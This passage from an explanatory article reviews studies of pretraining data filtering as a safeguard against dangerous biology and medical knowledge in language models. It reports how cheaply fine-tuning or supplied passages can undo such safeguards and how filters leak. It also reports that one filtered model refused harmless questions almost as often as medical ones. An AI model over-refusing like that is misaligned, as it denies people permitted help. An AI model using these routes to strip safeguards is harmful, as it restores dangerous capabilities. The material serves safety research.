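The researchers then fine-tuned the models on up to 305 million tokens of the kind of text that had been filtered out, over about 10,000 steps. The filtered models withstood more than ten times as much of this fine-tuning as models with safeguards added after training. Fine-tuning on ordinary Wikipedia text quickly undid circuit breaking but did not improve the filtered models' scores on the biology. This matters because companies often fine-tune models for innocent reasons and could accidentally remove a weaker safeguard.

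O'Brien and colleagues also tried giving models false information about the subject, somewhat like the cover stories that protected Ultra. This did not clearly improve on filtering, and it often raised the filtered models' test scores. The researchers suspect that even false biology made the models better at guessing.

### When someone supplies the missing material

The filtered models could still use sensitive information supplied in the prompt, just as a cashier who does not know the combination can dial it if a robber reads it out. They did well on a set of 1,000 questions about biological threats when the prompt included a passage containing the answer. Adding circuit breaking mostly prevented this, but no model withstood fine-tuning and such a passage together.

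An agent with a search tool could find such passages. O'Brien and colleagues point out that a person could use the same search tool, so the model might add little. This argument is reassuring if the person needs one fact, but less so if the hard part is understanding and combining many papers.

A company that keeps its weights private could make use of this weakness by training a filtered model and connecting it to a database of sensitive biology only when a trusted user is asking. The model would then receive the information on a need-to-know basis, and the company could withdraw access at any time.

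### Larger models and the cost of retraining

O'Brien and colleagues concede that 10,000 steps of fine-tuning is not much in absolute terms. In *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026) estimate that one such run costs about $50 in computing time, which makes computing power a small obstacle. They treat such a run as enough to reverse the safeguard, whereas O'Brien and colleagues describe it as a test that the models withstood.

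Suitable text may cost the attacker much more. The public datasets and tests that O'Brien and colleagues relied on cost over $200,000 to make, and truly dangerous material should be harder to assemble. The price of data would then make up most of the attacker's cost c in the model from the first section. But a developer that filters its training data also creates a collection of the documents an attacker needs, and anyone who can open that collection is a knowledge holder, even if the model is not. O'Brien and colleagues did not release theirs.

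Maiwald and colleagues tested models with up to 3 billion weights that predict protein sequences instead of text. Leaving viral proteins out of the training data hurt the larger models more than the smaller ones. Fine-tuning on the missing proteins restored the lost performance. This cost $47 to $79 for the largest model and less for smaller ones.

Later work has used smaller language models than *Deep Ignorance* did. Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues trained models with 50 million to 5 billion weights for *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* (2026). The gap between filtered and unfiltered models on the excluded subjects widened as the models got larger. The researchers suggest that small models mostly learn general features of language, which they can learn from any text, while large ones learn more from specialised text. They ran the largest sizes only once and have not verified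 the trend in leading commercial models.

Rathi and Radford found the same trend in models with up to 1.8 billion weights. At that size, an unfiltered model needed only about one thirtieth as much training to match a model trained without medical documents at predicting medical text. When the researchers instead removed medical words and phrases wherever they occurred, the fraction was one seven-thousandth. However, larger filtered models needed less fine-tuning to catch up, as a share of their original training.

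Estimates of how much fine-tuning undoes a filter vary widely. *Beyond Data Filtering* (Shilov, Cloud and colleagues, 2025) removed biology from a small model trained on Wikipedia, and *DETER* (Glarou and Jaggi, 2026) removed medicine from models with up to a billion weights.

| Study | Largest model (weights) | Fine-tuning needed to match an unfiltered model |
|---|---|---|
| Shilov and colleagues | 254 million | 85 to 92 million tokens, against 13 million after unlearning |
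| Glarou and Jaggi | 1 billion | 0.1 million tokens |
| Rathi and Radford | 1.8 billion | 1.5 to 13 times as much as after unlearning |
| O'Brien and colleagues | 6.9 billion | Withstood up to 305 million tokens |

Part of the variation probably comes from what the researchers measured. Glarou and Jaggi tested how well a model predicted medical articles, while O'Brien and colleagues asked about particular facts. A model may pick up the vocabulary and style of medical articles long before it learns many facts.

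Glarou and Jaggi also strengthened a filter by adjusting the model at regular intervals during training to make it worse at predicting some of the removed documents. Their largest model then needed 2.1 million tokens to catch up, about twenty times as many as with filtering alone, and lost a little more of its biology knowledge.

Filtering therefore seems to leave larger models further behind on the missing subject, at least up to 5 billion weights. It is much less clear whether larger models are also harder to retrain, and none of these studies tested a language model larger than the one in *Deep Ignorance*.

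### What filters miss and what they remove

The developer has to know in advance what to exclude, the same difficulty the 9/11 Commission saw in need-to-know rules. In one experiment, Roland and colleagues labelled only half their training data by subject, so the filter let through unlabelled documents on the excluded subjects. The resulting model predicted text on those subjects as well as an unfiltered model does after 85 per cent of its training.

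Their own method did better, at 60 per cent. It puts what the model learns about each sensitive subject in a separate module, which also tends to absorb the unlabelled material. The developer can delete the virology module before publishing the weights, or switch it on only for approved users, much like admitting people to a compartment.

Small fragments can also get past a filter. Rathi and Radford recall that GPT-2, an early OpenAI model trained on English documents, learned some basic French from phrases quoted in them.

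A capable model may also infer a fact that appears nowhere in its training data. For example, an unnamed city's distances from three known cities are usually enough to locate it, even though no single distance is. *Simple Mechanistic Explanations for Out-Of-Context Reasoning* (2025) summarises a 2024 study by Treutlein and colleagues in which models learned a concept from many examples, none of which was enough on its own to identify it. In *Out-of-Context Abduction* (2025), OpenAI's GPT-4o used facts it had learned about fictional chatbots to infer which of them had produced certain responses. The smaller GPT-4o mini showed no sign of this ability.

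Neither experiment involved dangerous science, where the missing steps may be much harder to guess. But both suggest that filters could become less effective as models get better at inferring what was filtered out. The scaling tests cannot rule this out because they used models far less capable than GPT-4o.

A wider filter would catch more of these clues but remove more useful knowledge. Shilov and colleagues note that the classifier in *Deep Ignorance* caught 98 per cent of the target documents, but that only 44 per cent of the documents it flagged were targets. For every 1,000 target documents, it would miss 20 and flag about 1,250 harmless ones. Even a perfect classifier could not separate good uses from bad when both depend on the same knowledge. Roland and colleagues give the example of vaccine manufacture, which overlaps with the development of biological weapons.

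Filtering also seems to work better for facts than for behaviour. O'Brien and colleagues point to other research in which removing toxic text sometimes made models easier to manipulate, perhaps because a model needs some exposure to abuse to learn to avoid it. But a model can still learn to refuse medical questions after medical content is filtered from its training data. Rathi and Radford removed medical words from the data and then trained the model to refuse medical questions, which it did twice as often as an unfiltered model with the same refusal training. When they removed whole medical documents instead, the model did worse, refusing harmless questions almost as often as medical ones.

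A developer may also discover only after release that a subject it left in the training data is dangerous. It can filter the data again and train a new model, but people who downloaded the old one will still have it.
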